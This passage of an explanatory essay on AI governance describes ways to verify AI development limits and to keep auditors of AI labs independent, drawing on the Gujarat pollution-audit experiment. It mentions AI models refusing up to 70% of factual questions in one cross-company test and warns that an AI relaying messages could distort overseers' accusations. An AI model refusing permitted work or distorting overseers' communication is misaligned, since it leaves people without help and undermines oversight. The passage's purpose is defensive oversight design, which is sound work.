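Governments or companies that agreed to limit AI development would need similar evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification. One uses features built into AI chips, two use separate devices attached to the chips or the data centre, and three rely on people. A government that distrusts the chips could still get some evidence from the separate devices or from staff.

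| Method | What a rival could confirm | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Secure areas inside AI chips | The chip ran the declared program | Some chips have them, but they need more research before regulators could rely on them |
| Recordings of data-centre traffic | Declared work accounts for the data that went in and out | Proposed |
| Electrical sensors | The chips' power use fits the declared work | Early measurements on a single chip |
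| Inspection of training data | The data comply with agreed limits | Proposed, and the limits may be hard to define |
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Employees know of no secret or forbidden work | Needs no new technology |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that a developer could use a chip's secure area to prove facts about a program without revealing the model or its training data. Nvidia's H100 already has such an area, but the paper cites an earlier assessment that these areas did not yet support work spread over several chips, which is how companies train large models.

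A separate device could record a data centre's traffic without depending on the chip. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a verifier records the time and a hash of all traffic entering and leaving the data centre. A hash is a short code calculated from data. Any change to the data would almost certainly change the code, but nobody can practically reconstruct the data from it. If the verifier later asks, the company has to show that its declared work would have produced the recorded traffic. This would reveal undeclared work, but someone else would have to decide whether the declared work was allowed.

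Electrical measurements could provide a further check, because training a model and answering users' questions draw power differently. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements from one Nvidia H200 chip, including cases where training was hidden among declared work for users. Measurements from a data centre with thousands of chips could be harder to interpret.

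Like warhead inspections, these methods can check only what inspectors have found. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) assumes that inspectors have found and are monitoring the vast majority of AI chips, and acknowledges that checks on those chips cannot rule out research in secret data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff, which could help to expose such research. They can also reveal whether a developer is keeping a loosely worded safety promise, whereas technical checks usually confirm only narrow claims.

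Imperfect evidence could be enough for a joint pause. In the earlier example, each of two companies put the chance that the other would pause at 56%, but needed it to be 60% before pausing itself. Sensors that raised both estimates by four percentage points could lead both companies to pause.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Evidence is less useful if the person who collects it depends on the organisation they are examining. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Plants chose and paid their own auditors. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so auditors had evidently been skipping measurements. The rules barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator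 to disqualify auditors who cheated, but the regulator still considered the reports useless.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on 473 plants over two years. They randomly chose about half the plants for four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
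3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. The new system cut false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings.

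The plants' emissions were also 0.21 standard deviations lower on average than those of plants under the old system, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Those plants faced the greatest risk from accurate reports, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants that did not choose or pay them. This is good evidence that the incentives mattered, not just which firms took part. But the researchers introduced the changes together, so they could not measure how much each contributed. They argue that the changes support one another. Repeated readings do little if an auditor still needs a reputation for leniency to find work, and random assignment does little if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

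### Who should choose AI evaluators

In a similar scheme for AI, companies would pay into a common fund. A body independent of them would assign evaluators at random, set their fees and have a second evaluator repeat a fifth of the audits. If an evaluator misreported results in five audits, there would be a 67% chance that at least one of those audits was repeated.

The effect could be weaker in AI evaluation than in pollution measurement. The engineering colleges used the same standard procedures as the auditors, so a large disagreement suggested that somebody had cheated. But two honest evaluators of an AI model could easily disagree because they used different prompts or interpreted the model's behaviour differently. Paying them to agree might discourage them from reporting an unusual fault. The scheme could instead measure evaluators' accuracy by giving them some models with planted faults,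 as the AVNG's builders measured accuracy with known samples.

There are also far fewer qualified evaluators than people who can measure smoke. If there were only two or three to choose from, a company could cultivate all of them, and random assignment would do little to prevent it. A central fund would not guarantee independence either if the company could still control access or publication, as Anthropic could when METR reviewed its risk report.

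Rival companies can already evaluate one another without such a scheme. OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August 2025. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, while OpenAI's o3 generally behaved well. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, though they gave fewer wrong answers as a result.

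A competitor has the skill to find faults and a commercial reason to report them. Because the models were public, other researchers could also repeat many of the tests. But the companies took part voluntarily, and the exchange did not cover unreleased models, which outsiders are least able to examine. If two companies tested each other regularly, each might be lenient in the hope of leniency in return, much as the fixed pairs in Abbink's bribery experiment returned favours. An independent evaluator could discourage this by repeating a random sample of the tests.

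A wider programme of outside audits is due to begin soon. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. On 3 December they agreed with the administration's AI task force that, by 31 December, each would hire an outside auditor and form an internal team to monitor its models' safety. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor calling the accord nonbinding, and Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline.

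The auditors will give each company's overseers another source of evidence. But if the companies choose and pay the auditors, as the word "hire" suggests, the auditors will have much the same incentives as Gujarat's did under the old system. An auditor who wants to keep a contract, or win one from another of the six companies, has a reason to be lenient. Gujarat's plants at least had to send their reports to a regulator that could shut them down.

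The task force could improve the arrangement without new technology by assigning the auditors itself and having a second firm repeat some of their work. A foreign government might still distrust an auditor that American officials had chosen. Following the example of the AVNG, the task force could partly address this by letting the distrustful party help design the tests and choose some of them.

### Rules for accusations between overseers

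Overseers sometimes have to judge claims about one another as well as about AI systems. A company might hear that a tester has leaked secrets, or that an evaluator has hidden a finding in return for a favour. Agreeing on rules for judging such claims before anyone is accused makes the rules harder to bend against a particular person.

| Rule | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Overseers can contact one another directly, without an AI system drafting or relaying the messages | Mathematical proof that honest parties cannot reliably coordinate through dishonest intermediaries, but no trial among AI overseers |
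| Someone outside the dispute keeps the original records | Hashes reliably reveal altered files, but not missing ones |
| The company protects whistleblowers from retaliation | Researchers on verification recommend whistleblower programmes, but have not measured their effect in AI companies |
| Overseers test an accusation before excluding anyone | Repeated checks were one of several changes that together greatly reduced false reports in Gujarat, but their separate effect is unknown. Historical cases show the cost of acting too soon, but nobody has tried the full procedure |

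A direct channel could be as simple as a list of telephone numbers and a regular meeting. Overseers may use AI for most of their work, but they should write warnings and accusations themselves. An AI system could alter the meaning of an accusation by making it sound more certain, even if it got every fact right. AI can imitate voices and faces, so unexpected requests like the ones the American observers made in Sarov are less reliable proof of identity than they were in 2009. The overseers should meet in person when an accusation is serious.

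A company could send an outside evaluator a hash of each day's original logs. The hash would reveal nothing about the contents, but the evaluator could later use it to tell whether anyone had changed the logs. The company should start before there is a dispute, because a hash cannot show that a file was genuine when it was hashed. It should also number the records in sequence so that gaps are easier to notice.

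Whistleblowers can report records that a company left out. They should be protected as long as they honestly believed the claim, even if it proves wrong, because careful reviewers also raise false alarms. The protection should cover contact with a regulator or an approved evaluator, since the company could otherwise treat the warning as a breach of confidentiality. Others don't have to believe the whistleblower, but they should check the claim.

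A company should check an accusation before excluding the reviewer, because when few reviewers are compromised, most of those accused may be honest. Suppose that 1% of reviewers are compromised, and that 90% of compromised reviewers and 5% of honest ones are accused. An accused reviewer then has only a 15% chance of being compromised, and a company that excluded everyone accused would exclude more than five honest reviewers for each compromised one. An independent check with the same error rates would raise the chance to 77% if it supported the accusation and lower it to 2% if it did not.

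A company could set out the procedure in advance:

1. The accuser writes down the claim and says what evidence would disprove it.
2. Someone outside the dispute collects the original records, without relying on the AI system under review.
3. That person finds out whether the supporting evidence comes from several sources or one.
4. The accused sees the evidence and responds.
5. A second person repeats the most important check.
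6. A panel that includes neither side decides by a fixed date.

During its mole search, the CIA pressed Peter Karlow to resign even though the FBI had concluded that he was not the Soviet agent, which shows why the decision has to depend on the result of the check. A deadline also matters, because an unresolved accusation can damage a reviewer's influence almost as much as a guilty verdict.

Until the panel decides, the accused reviewer should keep working where possible, with a colleague repeating any check that could affect a decision. If there is a serious risk of sabotage or leaks, the company may have to suspend some of the reviewer's access. It should still test any warning the reviewer has given about an AI system, since a compromised reviewer can report a real fault. Pausing the system during that test should need no more votes than usual. Otherwise, anyone who wanted to keep a faulty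 system running would have a reason to accuse the person who found the fault.
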